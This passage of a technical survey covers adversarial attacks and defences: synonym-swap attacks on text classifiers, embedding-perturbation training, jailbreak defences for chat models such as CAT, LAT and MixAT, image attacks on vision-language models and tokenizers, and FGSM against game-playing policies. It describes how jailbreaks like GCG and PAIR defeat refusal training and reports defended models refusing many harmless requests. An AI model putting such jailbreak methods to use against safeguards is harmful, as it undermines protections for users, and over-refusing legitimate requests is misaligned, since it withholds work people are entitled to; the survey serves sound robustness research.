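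Most of the fall came from the limit on word similarity. Without it, the attack's success rate returned to between 52.9% and 87.1%. Dropping only the sentence-encoder limit raised it to between 22.9% and 45.0%, and dropping only the grammar check raised it by less than 2 points. The altered film reviews also became harder to spot, with workers identifying them with 58.8% accuracy.

Some of the attacks that survived are clearly valid. One changed "Skip the film" to "Skip the films" in a review that told readers to buy the soundtrack instead, and BERT then classified the review as positive. The strict limits probably exclude other valid attacks, because a threshold chosen from average ratings rejects some swaps that readers would accept. The success rates of 5% to 15% therefore probably understate how often a valid word swap exists.

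### Whether readers still see the same label

A text can lose some of its meaning and still keep its label. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) checked the sentiment of altered reviews, and its results for TextFooler were much more favourable. The attack fooled a RoBERTa classifier on 99.4% of 170 IMDB reviews, and judges still saw the original sentiment in 93% of the texts that fooled the classifier. The 93% figure is somewhat inflated because the study left out texts whose average rating was exactly neutral.

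Forty-three crowd workers also played the attacker. They swapped words one at a time, saw the classifier's response after each change, and could see which words influenced it most. When they were free to use any words, they fooled the classifier 86% of the time. When they had to keep the meaning and the grammar, their success rate fell to 48.8%, and only 58% of those successes kept the original sentiment. Evidently people, like algorithms, find the constraints hard to satisfy. But the workers' successful, sentiment-preserving attacks took an average of only 10.9 queries, compared with 515 for TextFooler and 3,558 for the genetic attack.

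Hou and colleagues found that altered single sentences kept their original label much less often. They took 100 sentences from SST-2 on which both TextGrad and the gradient-free attack BAE-R had fooled BERT, and asked four annotators whether each altered version was positive or negative. The annotators gave the original label to 43.5% of TextGrad's versions and 39.75% of BAE-R's. Since there were only two labels, they agreed with BERT's prediction for the altered version more often than with the original label.

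In the IMDB study, 82% of BAE-R's successful texts had kept their sentiment. The length of the texts probably explains much of the difference. An IMDB review is about 200 words long, and the reviewer usually states their opinion several times. BAE-R's sentiment-preserving attacks changed only about 4% of those words. The SST-2 test allowed changes to as many as 25% of the words, and in a single sentence, changing one adjective can change the whole opinion.

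### Are gradients needed?

TextFooler and BAE-R fool classifiers without gradients, so gradients are useful only if they make attacks more successful or faster. In Hou and colleagues' tests on SST-2, TextFooler succeeded against BERT 82.8% of the time. This was 11 percentage points behind TextGrad, which had the same limit on changed words, and 3 points behind GBDA, which had no such limit. But TextFooler took 1.03 seconds per sentence, compared with 3.65 for TextGrad and 11.44 for GBDA. On the other four datasets, TextFooler was 12 to 19 points behind TextGrad.

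Part of that lead comes from TextGrad's candidate words, since the gradient-free greedy search using the same candidates was only 2.5 to 14 points behind. HotFlip also used these candidates but ranked them by gradient, and its success rate on SST-2 was 32 points lower than the greedy search's. Ranking candidates by a rough gradient estimate can therefore work less well than running the classifier on each one.

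Gradient methods can also need more runs of the classifier than TextFooler on short texts. One TextGrad attempt takes 400 forward and 400 backward passes, and a GBDA attack takes 1,000 of each, while TextFooler averages 77 queries on short film reviews. The gradient saves more work on longer texts. Xu and colleagues tuned HotFlip and TextFooler to the same strength and timed them on Yelp reviews. On reviews of up to 50 tokens, HotFlip took 0.3 seconds and TextFooler took 1.0. On reviews of up to 200 tokens, HotFlip took 0.6 seconds and TextFooler took 8.0. This comparison favours HotFlip because it didn't have to check that its swaps preserved the meaning.

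Counting only the attacks that preserve the label would also lower the success rates. If the rates of label preservation that annotators found held for every successful attack on SST-2, TextGrad's success rate would fall from 93.5% to about 41%, and BAE-R's from 86.6% to about 34%. TextGrad would still be ahead, but both methods would lose more than half of their apparent successes.

### When the attacker need not hide

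One reply to these studies is that many real attackers don't care whether the text looks natural. Morris and colleagues agree in some cases, such as when someone alters a document to distribute it illegally. The people who download it know about the changes and don't mind, as long as they can still understand it. Morris and colleagues conclude that the right constraints depend on the purpose of the attack.

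This justifies dropping the requirements for fluency and disguise, but usually not the requirement that the text keep its correct label. A spam message still has to sell something, and a toxic comment still has to insult someone. If an attack turns an insult into a compliment, a filter that lets it through is working correctly. Wallace and colleagues' conspicuous trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" meets the label requirement because it leaves the review itself unchanged. If an attack makes the review incoherent, the requirement isn't met, because nobody can say what the correct label would be.

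Preserving the original label matters less when the attacker wants a particular output instead of a wrong answer. The trigger that made GPT-2 produce racist text had no such label, so any input that produced racist text was a success, however odd it looked.

### Is valid adversarial text hard to find, or rare?

An attack may fail under strict limits because the search missed a valid adversarial text or because none exists. Better use of gradients would help only in the first case. Morris and colleagues separated the two cases by keeping the limits fixed and changing the search. The table compares TextFooler's greedy search with the genetic search on short film reviews. The greedy figure of 91.1% comes from a different run than the 86.6% in the earlier table.

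| Limits | Search | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Greedy | 91.1% | 77.0 |
| Original | Genetic | 95.0% | 3,225.7 |
| Strict | Greedy | 10.6% | 27.1 |
| Strict | Genetic | 12.0% | 4,431.6 |

Under the strict limits, the genetic search used about 160 times as many queries as the greedy search and gained only 1.4 points. Loosening the limits added about 80 points to either search. The greedy search needed fewer queries under the strict limits, probably because few replacements passed the filters. Neither search tries every combination, so both could miss some valid texts. Still, these results suggest that most failures happen because few or no adversarial texts satisfy the limits.

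Gradients add little when the attacker may only swap words for synonyms. With loose limits, a search that takes little compute succeeds about nine times in ten, and with strict limits, few adversarial examples exist. Gradients help more when the attacker may change very few words, as in TextGrad's results with a 5% limit, or when there are too many possible inputs to query one by one, as with Wallace and colleagues' triggers for question answering.

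The evidence that valid adversarial text is rare comes from synonym swaps against classifiers such as BERT. It doesn't apply to misspellings such as HotFlip's character edits, which usually fooled the classifier without misleading readers. Morris and colleagues leave open how well BERT would handle whole-sentence paraphrases that reliably keep the meaning.

A low success rate per text can be enough for an attacker who chooses which text to send. Morris and colleagues' strict attack failed on more than nine in ten of 9,595 film reviews but still produced 825 adversarial examples.

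## Training language models on perturbed embeddings

To perturb embeddings during training, an engineer moves a text's vectors slightly in the direction that raises the loss, then trains the model to give the right label anyway. The vectors never have to be turned back into words, so the method needs no search over words and takes about one extra forward and backward pass. The benefit to the model is less obvious, since nobody can type such an input.

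Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, found that training a model on perturbed embeddings reduces its mistakes on ordinary text. They offer the method only as a regulariser, a technique for reducing overfitting. They say it is "no longer intended as a defense against an adversary" because a perturbed embedding doesn't correspond to any word and an attacker presumably can't reach the embedding layer.

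### Noise that the model cannot outgrow

Pixels have a fixed brightness range, but a model learns its own embeddings and could make a perturbation of fixed size harmless by making them longer. If every embedding doubled in length and the next layer's weights halved, the predictions would stay the same, but the perturbation would have half its former effect. Miyato and colleagues prevent this by normalising each embedding v:

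v̄ = (v − E(v)) / √Var(v).

They compute the mean and variance over the whole vocabulary, weighting each word by its frequency in the training text. Each coordinate then has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, however long the original embeddings become.

They join the normalised embeddings of all the words in a text into one long vector s. If g is the gradient of log p(y | s), the log-probability of the right label, the perturbation is

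r = −ε g/‖g‖₂.

The minus sign makes the correct label less likely. As with any ℓ2 limit, the step follows the gradient itself instead of its sign. For the word "fine" in the four-word vocabulary, where the loss gradient was (−0.4, 0.6), FGSM moves the vector by (−ε, ε), while this step moves it by about (−0.55ε, 0.83ε). In a longer text, this step barely changes the vectors of words that have little effect on the loss.

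The limit ε applies to the whole text, so each word moves very little. Miyato and colleagues found that ε = 5 worked well on IMDB, where reviews average 239 words and each embedding has 256 coordinates. A typical review's vector therefore has a length of about √(239 × 256), or 247, and the perturbation is about 2% of that. Replacing each perturbed embedding with the nearest word would almost certainly restore the original review.

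### Training without labels

Ordinary adversarial training needs the correct label to compute the loss, but virtual adversarial training uses the model's own prediction instead, so it can also learn from unlabelled text. It looks for the perturbation that most changes the predicted probabilities, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. It then trains the model to make the same prediction with and without the perturbation.

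The divergence is at its minimum at the original text, so its gradient there is zero and gives no direction for the perturbation. Miyato and colleagues therefore add a tiny random vector to the embeddings, compute the gradient at that point, and rescale it to length ε. The divergence is roughly quadratic near its minimum, so this gradient points more towards the directions in which the prediction is most sensitive than the random vector does.

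To test both methods, they trained an LSTM first to predict the next word and then to classify film reviews, using 25,000 labelled examples. Virtual adversarial training also used 50,000 unlabelled reviews.

| Training on IMDB | Test error |
|---|---|
| No perturbation | 7.39% |
| Random noise, labelled reviews | 7.20% |
| Random noise, labelled and unlabelled reviews | 6.78% |
| Adversarial | 6.21% |
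| Virtual adversarial | 5.91% |
| Adversarial and virtual adversarial | 6.09% |

Normalisation doesn't explain the improvement, since the error without it was 7.33%. Random noise helped less, as it had on images, but adding it to both labelled and unlabelled reviews still reduced the error by 0.61 percentage points, compared with 1.48 for virtual adversarial training. About two-fifths of virtual adversarial training's benefit may therefore come from making predictions consistent on unlabelled reviews, whatever the direction of the noise.

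The training also moved words with opposite meanings further apart. After training without perturbations, "bad" was the third-nearest word to "good". It fell to 19th after adversarial training and 21st after virtual adversarial training.

Error also fell on product reviews, news and encyclopedia entries. But on Rotten Tomatoes, a set of short excerpts from film reviews, virtual adversarial training alone raised the error from 17.9% to 19.1%. Miyato and colleagues suspect that the loss on unlabelled text outweighed the loss on the few labelled excerpts. Adversarial and virtual adversarial training together reduced the error to 16.6%.

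### Steps towards real words

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, wanted perturbations that people could interpret. For each word in a text, they find the ten words with the nearest embeddings and compute dₖ, a vector of length 1 that points from the original word towards neighbour k. The perturbation is a weighted sum of these directions, r = Σ αₖdₖ. The gradient with respect to each weight is

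∂J/∂αₖ = dₖ·∇J,

which is HotFlip's estimate for that swap divided by the distance between the two words. For "fine" in the toy vocabulary, it is 0.71 for "poor", 0.57 for "dull" and −0.27 for "good". The perturbation therefore moves towards "poor" and "dull" and away from "good".

This restriction made almost no difference on IMDB, although Sato and colleagues had expected it to make the regulariser less effective. The error was 6.08% with the restriction and 6.12% in their own run of Miyato and colleagues' adversarial training. With unlabelled reviews, the errors were 5.66% and 5.69%. Each gap is ten reviews or fewer out of 25,000. The restricted version had a lower error on Rotten Tomatoes (14.24% against 15.84%) but a slightly higher one on DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia entries (0.99% against 0.92%).

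The perturbations were much easier to interpret than those from the unrestricted method. In one positive text, the perturbation pointed from "better" towards "worse", whereas the unrestricted one pointed from the end-of-text marker towards "Analyze". Replacing "better" with "worse" might change the correct label, so an interpretable perturbation doesn't always lead to a valid adversarial example. Other swaps did produce valid examples, such as changing "this sorry movie" to "that sorry movie", which made the trained classifier label a scathing review positive.

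### Whether the training resists real edits

That example shows that a classifier trained on perturbed embeddings can still fail after a trivial change. To measure how often this happens, Ebrahimi and colleagues trained their character-level news classifier in four ways, then attacked each version with HotFlip.

| Training | Error on unaltered text | HotFlip success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
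| Perturbed embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| Random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| HotFlip character swaps | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on real swaps reduced the attack's success rate by about 29 points, compared with about 11 for training on perturbed embeddings. It also improved accuracy on unaltered text more, even though Miyato and colleagues designed their embedding perturbations for regularisation.

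The comparison gives training on real swaps an advantage, because the test used the same kind of edit. Ebrahimi and colleagues also had to adapt the embedding method from words to characters, and they didn't test insertions or deletions. Even so, HotFlip succeeded more than two-thirds of the time against the best-defended classifier. In training, they computed one gradient and swapped 20% of the characters at once, whereas the test attack used a more thorough beam search.

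Some protection does carry over from embeddings to text. In *PerturbScore*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2023) measured how large an embedding perturbation must be to have the same effect as a real edit, using BERT classifiers of film reviews and news. They replaced words at random or with TextFooler and recorded how far the classifier's output shifted. They then used PGD to find the smallest ℓ2 limit, ε, within which an embedding perturbation could cause an equal shift.

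The number of replaced words predicted the matching ε only moderately well, with rank correlations of 0.58 to 0.68 (1 would mean identical rankings). BERTScore, a similarity measure based on contextual embeddings, did better, at 0.64 to 0.77. A network trained to predict ε from the text and its edits reached 0.84 to 0.95. But when trained on one dataset and tested on the other, its correlation fell to 0.64, about the same as for word counts. The relation between edits and ε seems to depend heavily on the kind of text.

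They ran the same test on a model trained with FreeLB, a form of adversarial training on embeddings. For random word replacements in news items, the matching ε was at most 0.2 in 86% of cases for ordinary BERT, but in only 30% for the FreeLB model. Equal protection against both kinds of change would have left the matching ε about the same, so the increase suggests that FreeLB protected the model more against embedding perturbations than against word replacements.

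Li, Ren and colleagues take a more favourable view, arguing that such training narrows the gap between the two kinds of perturbation. They point out that ε was easier to predict for the FreeLB models in three of four comparisons. That makes the relation more regular, but it doesn't mean the protection carries over in full. They also caution that perturbations with similar effects are not necessarily equivalent, and they didn't test large language models.

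### From regulariser to defence in large models

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chat model to comply with harmful requests it was trained to refuse. Since 2024, researchers have used embedding perturbations to defend against jailbreaks, mainly because training on actual adversarial prompts takes so much computation. R2D2, for example, trains a model on suffixes found by GCG, an attack that uses gradients to choose tokens. Each suffix takes about 2,570 forward and backward passes.

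*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) perturbs the embeddings of a harmful request. Each token's embedding can move by at most 5% to 10% of the average embedding length, depending on the model. Ten gradient steps, which take 20 passes through the model, find a perturbation that makes a harmful answer more likely, and the model learns to refuse despite it. The method, CAT, also trains on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful. A variant, CAPO, doesn't need those conversations because its loss keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

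According to the paper, the whole training takes 299 times less computation than R2D2. Updating the model on one batch took 3.2 seconds, compared with 1,567.8 seconds for R2D2.

The experiments tested five models of 2 to 7 billion parameters against GCG and two attacks that write readable jailbreaks, AutoDAN and PAIR. Average robustness improved on every model, although the training included none of these attacks. PAIR succeeded on 10% of test requests against a CAT-trained Zephyr model, compared with 40% against the R2D2 version. It still succeeded often against the CAT versions of Mistral and Phi-3. The CAPO version of Phi-3 resisted all three attacks, though the test set had only 40 requests.

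The same fine-tuning without the perturbation gave Gemma no extra robustness. A single step of length ε, as in FGSM, made the model about as robust as ten steps did, but reduced its usefulness slightly more.

Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, and suggest that evaluations could use embedding attacks in place of GCG. Their p-value of 0.0075 is what a correlation of that size would have with only four data points, so this is weak evidence for replacing a test that uses real tokens.

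### Token suffixes and rephrased requests

*MixAT* (2025) compares several of these defences and counts a request as broken if any attack in the test succeeds. Besides CAT, it tests latent adversarial training (LAT), which perturbs a model's hidden layers. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) uses PGD during training to find an ℓ2-limited change to the residual stream, the vector that each layer reads and adds to. MixAT's own method rephrases harmful requests as persuasive prompts, then perturbs their embeddings.

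The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B on 40 harmful requests. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the next column gives the share of 250 harmless requests that the model answered instead of refusing.

| Training | MMLU score | Harmless requests answered | GCG success | PAIR success | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 77.7% | 99.2% | 70.0% | 82.5% | 100.0% |
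| CAT | 76.5% | 52.4% | 5.0% | 72.5% | 92.5% |
| LAT | 72.7% | 78.8% | 27.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% |
| Rephrased requests only | 77.1% | 71.6% | 67.5% | 50.0% | 85.0% |
| MixAT | 75.6% | 40.4% | 5.0% | 7.5% | 15.0% |

CAT protected the model well against GCG, a token-level attack not used in training, but hardly at all against PAIR's rephrasings. Training on rephrased requests alone helped against PAIR but barely against GCG. Combining the two methods protected the model against both attacks. A plausible reason for the difference is that CAT moves each token's embedding a short way and leaves the wording of the request unchanged, while rephrasing replaces the wording.

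LAT's results depended heavily on the training run. On Llama3-8B, at least one attack succeeded on 40.0% of requests to the published LAT model, but on 67.5% when *MixAT* retrained it with the public code.

Training the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model costs an estimated $192 with R2D2, $20 with CAT, $11 with MixAT and $8 with LAT. MixAT costs less than CAT because it trains for fewer steps. Adding some GCG suffixes to MixAT's training on Qwen2.5-14B raised the cost from $30 to $243 and reduced the number of requests on which attacks succeeded from six to two out of 40. Shorter suffixes might make such training cheaper. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes work from 2025 which found that training on suffixes of one length can protect against suffixes whose length grows with the square of the training length.

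### What the models lose

On Qwen2.5-14B, CAT lowered the MMLU score by only 1.2 points but made the model refuse nearly half of the harmless requests. With CAT, the 32-billion-parameter version lost 1.4 points on MMLU, and the share of harmless requests it answered fell from 98.8% to 42.0%. Zephyr answered 74.0% of harmless requests after training with MixAT and 50.0% after CAT. The MixAT researchers claim the best trade-off between robustness and usefulness, but on Qwen2.5-14B, MixAT's extra robustness over CAT came with even more refusals of harmless requests.

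Xhonneux and colleagues explain that knowledge tests miss refusals of harmless requests because evaluators usually run MMLU without the formatting that marks a conversation, and models mostly refuse when that formatting is present. The training data can also teach a model to react to a request's style. The Zephyr model trained with R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered the same request when it began "Could you please". Polite phrasing could also get it to answer harmful requests. Xhonneux and colleagues saw the same pattern when they chatted with their own models. The likely cause is that most of the harmful requests in the training data are blunt commands.

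A larger ε generally makes a model more robust and less useful. Seven Gemma models trained with different settings ranged from very robust but useless to slightly more capable but less robust than the original model.

### Why the protection reaches tokens

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer the first theoretical account of why training on perturbed embeddings helps against token-based attacks. They study a simplified transformer with linear attention that must infer a linear rule from examples in its prompt while an attacker alters the last few. They prove an upper limit on the model's error under attack, and this limit falls as the ε used in training rises. This helps explain the protection, but lowering the upper limit doesn't guarantee a lower error, and real language models are far from linear.

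The limit also depends on the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much the matrix stretches inputs in different directions. The limit is lowest when none of these values is very large or very small. Fu and Wang therefore extend CAT with a penalty on the variance of the singular values, and report a better balance of robustness and usefulness across six language models and six attacks. Miyato and colleagues normalised their embeddings for a related reason, since the effect of a given ε depends on the scale of the embeddings.

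Embedding perturbations can also fail to help. *SecPO* (2026) tests them against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model is processing. Six versions of the training left Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct vulnerable to between 2.2% and 7.0% of the injections, compared with 1.8% for a static baseline without the perturbations. The baseline's low rate left little room for improvement.

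## Text and image inputs to the same large model

Image classifiers and text classifiers also differ in design, size and training data, so comparing attacks on the two can't isolate the effect of input type. A vision-language model takes an image and text together and outputs text. An attacker can perturb either input while most of the network stays the same.

### Two routes back from one loss

LLaVA, an open model that researchers often use to test adversarial attacks, has three parts. A vision encoder called CLIP divides a picture of 336 × 336 pixels into 576 patches and computes a vector for each. A small projection network converts these vectors into the same format as token embeddings. A language model, Vicuna, then processes them in one sequence with the embeddings of the user's question.

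The loss covers the whole answer. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, write it for an image x, a prompt p and a correct answer y₁, …, y_T as

J = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x, p).

As with a classifier, the attacker changes the input to raise this loss, or to lower the loss for a chosen answer. Backpropagation through the language model gives the gradient of the loss with respect to every vector in the input sequence, whether the vector came from an image patch or a word. The gradient gⱼ describes how the loss changes as the vector at position j changes.

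At an image position, the vector vⱼ is a differentiable function of the pixels, so the chain rule continues through the projection and the encoder:

∇ₓJ = Σⱼ (∂vⱼ/∂x)ᵀ gⱼ,

where the sum runs over the 576 patches. The attacker can take the sign of this gradient and run PGD exactly as on an image classifier. At a text position, the vector is a row copied from the embedding table, and the gradient stops there, short of the token itself. The attacker can still use gⱼ to score swaps to first order, or relax the choice of token, but has to finish with real tokens.

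An attacker who submits an image can produce vectors that match no word in the vocabulary, because the model converts the pixels into vectors. An attacker limited to text would have to round such vectors to those of actual words.

### What sharing a network leaves unequal

A picture of this size has 336 × 336 × 3, or 338,688, colour values, and at ε = 8/255 most of them can take any of 17 levels. That allows more than 10⁴⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ versions of a typical picture, whereas 30 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 allow about 10¹³⁵ texts. Neither set can be searched exhaustively. The pixel attacker's advantage comes from being able to change every value at once, so that the small effects add up, as in the εmn arithmetic for a linear model.

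The limits on changes to images and text have no common unit, so an attack's success on one can't be compared directly with success on the other. Changing each pixel value by at most 8/255 is too small a change to alter the right answer to a question about a picture. Adding 30 arbitrary tokens to a text prompt is a visible change, and the limit is much looser.

The text and image inputs also pass through components that were trained differently. Vicuna's token embeddings were trained on text with the rest of the language model. CLIP was trained separately to match images with captions, and was connected to Vicuna afterwards to make LLaVA. Images therefore pass through an extra network with its own weaknesses, and a successful image attack may reveal more about CLIP than about the language model.

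### Captioning and visual question answering

Malik and colleagues tested how much robustness depends on the image encoder by building versions of LLaVA-1.5, a model with about 7 billion parameters, with different encoders. They attacked captioning on two datasets and question answering on four, using 500 images from each. Their basic attack ran 100 steps of APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with one correct caption or answer as the label. Their ensemble attack used several correct captions or answers in turn, then used higher numerical precision to attack the remaining images again.

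The table shows averages at ε = 8/255. Captions have CIDEr scores, which measure agreement with captions written by people and can exceed 100.

| Vision encoder | Captions: no attack | APGD | Ensemble | Questions: no attack | APGD | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 12.5% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 39.0 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 25.9% | 14.2% |
| ViT-B/16, adversarially trained | 54.3 | 20.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 19.1% | 10.1% |
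| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 64.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 32.5% | 25.9% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with adversarial training of LLaVA | 92.1 | 65.3 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 34.0% | 30.2% |

With ordinary CLIP, a perturbation half as large did nearly as much damage. At 4/255, APGD alone cut the caption score to 9.6 and question-answering accuracy to 14.0%.

FARE is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on perturbed images. According to *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), its training aims to preserve the original image embeddings so that it can replace CLIP in a larger model with little loss of accuracy. Malik and colleagues argue that this requirement limits how robust it can become. Their AdvXLCLIP-L doesn't have to match CLIP's embeddings, because it learned from perturbed images and their captions at web scale and the team trained LLaVA around it. ViT-B/16 was also adversarially trained, but only on ImageNet, a labelled set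 of photographs, and it did worse than FARE. Scale and captions vary together in this comparison, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

*Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) also reports that LLaVA with ordinary CLIP fails almost completely at 8/255. The paper's fine-tuned encoder improved on FARE by an average of only 1.8 CIDEr points and 1.4 points of question-answering accuracy.

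Adversarial training of the larger model didn't make up for a fragile encoder. When Malik and colleagues adversarially trained LLaVA with an ordinary CLIP encoder, its caption score on unaltered images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and the ensemble attack still reduced its scores on both tasks to zero. The same training helped with AdvXLCLIP-L as the encoder, though updating the encoder as well made the model less robust to the ensemble attack than leaving it fixed.

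Adding random noise to attacked images provided more evidence that the weakness lies mainly in the encoder. The noise raised the cosine similarity between CLIP's features for the attacked and clean images from 0.53 to 0.71, and the answers recovered substantially. The defence held against an attacker who averaged the loss over many noisy copies, but Malik and colleagues say it doesn't extend to a fully adaptive white-box attacker.

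An attacker may not need the language model's gradient. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) assumes access only to the vision encoder and changes a picture of a tank so that the full model describes an ambulance. Since many systems share a public encoder, one perturbation might work against several of them. White-box scores don't show how often this happens with commercial models, whose weights outsiders don't have. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) cites an earlier black-box test in which altered images led Google's Bard to give wrong descriptions 22% of the time.

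### Models that read images as discrete codes

Some newer models convert a picture into tokens from a fixed list before processing it. Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, found that these models don't resist pixel attacks. This suggests that discrete input isn't what protects text.

A discrete image tokenizer encodes an image x as a sequence of vectors hᵢ(x), then replaces each hᵢ with the nearest vector in a codebook, a learned list e₁, …, e_K. This is the same operation as rounding an embedding to the nearest word. The output stays constant until hᵢ crosses the boundary between two codes, so the true gradient through this step is zero almost everywhere.

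Bhagwatkar and colleagues obtain a useful gradient in two ways. The first stops before the rounding and looks for the permitted perturbation δ that maximises

Σᵢ ‖hᵢ(x + δ) − hᵢ(x)‖²₂.

This attack needs only the encoder's weights and no label. The gradient is zero at the original input, as in virtual adversarial training, so the attack has to start from a slightly altered image. Ordinary gradient steps then push the vectors away from their original positions, which changes the codes.

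The second way, a straight-through estimate, attacks the whole model. The forward pass uses the real codes, but the backward pass treats the rounding step as if it had returned its input unchanged. Suppose that h is a single number, the only codes are 0 and 1, and h = 0.46. The model receives 0, and would still receive 0 if h were 0.47, so the true derivative with respect to h is zero. If the loss rises at a rate of 2 as the code increases, the straight-through estimate of that derivative is 2. The attack therefore keeps raising h, and once h passes 0.5 the model receives 1. The estimate is wrong at every point along the way, but it still moves h in a useful direction. Tokenizers already use this estimate in training, because their encoders couldn't learn through the rounding step without it.

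The table shows average accuracy under attacks on the full models, before and after Bhagwatkar and colleagues fine-tuned the tokenizer's encoder. FuseLIP represents images and text as vectors. UniTok is a tokenizer, tested both as a classifier and as the image tokenizer for a 7-billion-parameter language model.

| Model and task | Original: no attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | Fine-tuned: no attack | 2/255 | 4/255 |
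|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FuseLIP, classification and retrieval | 77.3% | 4.0% | 0.6% | 72.2% | 55.2% | 38.3% |
| UniTok, classification | 84.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 77.8% | 65.1% | 50.1% |
| UniTok with language model, questions | 66.9% | 10.0% | 6.4% | 59.1% | 47.1% | 39.4% |

The original models were about as fragile as LLaVA with CLIP, although the attacks and datasets differed too much for an exact comparison. The label-free attack was often nearly as strong as the full attack on classifiers, but it was weaker at small values of ε. The fine-tuning used the label-free attack at 8/255 and trained the encoder to keep its vectors near their original positions. With only the encoder changed, the larger models became much more robust to attacks on the whole system but lost 5 to 8 points of accuracy on unaltered inputs.

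Someone attacking these models through images can change the pixels in tiny steps, unlike someone attacking through text. The model rounds every image to a valid code, so the attacker doesn't need to find one.

### Changed codes do little harm by themselves

Even the attacks that failed against FuseLIP's original tokenizers changed about 125 of an image's 128 codes. *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* (Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of changing a code from that of moving the vector behind it by comparing two label-free attacks that push each vector towards the nearest boundary between codes. One attack gains nothing from moving the vector further once its code has changed, while the other keeps pushing it.

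AUC is 1 when a classifier ranks every diseased image above every healthy one and 0.5 when it does no better than chance. For a classifier that read the output of MedITok, a medical tokenizer, AUC was 0.919 without an attack. The attack that stopped at the boundary changed 99.3% of the codes and lowered AUC to 0.868. The attack that continued past it changed 98.6% and lowered AUC to 0.239. The perturbation limit was 2/255 on a brightness scale from −1 to 1, or 1/255 on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

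The same contrast appeared in LLaVA-Med, which answers questions about medical images using MedITok as its encoder. At four times that limit, both attacks changed nearly all the codes, but the first left 98% of answers unchanged and the second only 1%. Some of the altered answers reported disease in a healthy retina or called a malignant growth benign. This test covered about 100 answers from one model, so the size of the effect is clearer than how widely it applies. Neighbouring codes probably represent similar image content, which would explain why crossing one boundary has so little effect on the answers. Counting changed codes is therefore even less informative than counting changed words.

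### When an attack fails

In *Q-MLLM*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) draw the opposite conclusion about discrete codes. They added two rounding steps to a LLaVA-style model and report that it withstood nearly all the gradient-based image attacks they tried, which they attribute to the rounding blocking the gradient. But the loss in their attack fell before levelling off. A fully blocked gradient would have given no direction for changing the pixels, so some useful signal probably got through. A small codebook may still limit what a perturbed image can convey. Gradient blocking is a weaker explanation, because a straight-through estimate can supply the missing direction.

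Loughzali and colleagues tested such a defence, in which fine-tuned tokenizers kept AUC between 0.858 and 0.996 when a classifier took the reconstructed image as input. But AUC fell to about zero on all three tokenizers with learned codebooks when the attack used straight-through gradients against the defended model itself. FARE had a milder form of the same problem. With the same model and ε, its caption score was 39.0 under APGD but 13.0 under the ensemble attack.

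Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, found that the text optimisers of the time largely failed against language models trained to avoid harmful output, while image perturbations succeeded against every multimodal model they tested. Stronger token-search methods later succeeded on text too. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, matched the results of token search by using gradient descent on a continuous relaxation of the prompt.

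Carlini and colleagues had already suspected that the optimisers were weak, so they tested them on problems known to have solutions, where any failure would be due to the optimiser. They used brute force to find short contexts that made GPT-2 produce a harmless but very unlikely next token, then ran each optimiser to find any context with the same effect. ARCA, a gradient-guided token search, solved 11.1% of these problems and GBDA solved 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens to adjust, ARCA solved 30.6% and GBDA solved 9.5%.

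A failed attack may therefore mean that the optimiser is weak, not that the model is robust. Tests with known answers can reveal a weak optimiser, but only on problems small enough to solve first by brute force. Geisler and colleagues find that effective real tokens are much harder to obtain than effective mixtures of tokens, so discrete input does make the attacker's search harder. This protects a model less than a shortage of adversarial inputs would, because a better optimiser can make the search easier without any change to the model.

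## Gradient-sign perturbation of what a policy sees

An agent that plays a video game from the screen takes images as input, so an attacker can change every pixel slightly, as with an image classifier. But the FGSM formula needs a label y, and no dataset lists the right action for every screen. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) found a simple substitute for the label and used it to attack agents trained on Atari games.

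### The policy's own choice as the label

They assume that a trained policy is good at its task, so that its preferred action is the right one. Many policies output a probability for each action. The attack takes the most probable action, a*, as the label and uses the loss

J = −log π(a* | x),

where π(a* | x) is the probability that the policy gives to a* for the input x. The rest is ordinary FGSM. The step makes the policy less likely to take the action it would otherwise have taken. If that action was a mistake, the attack may push the agent towards a better one, but a well-trained policy makes few such mistakes.

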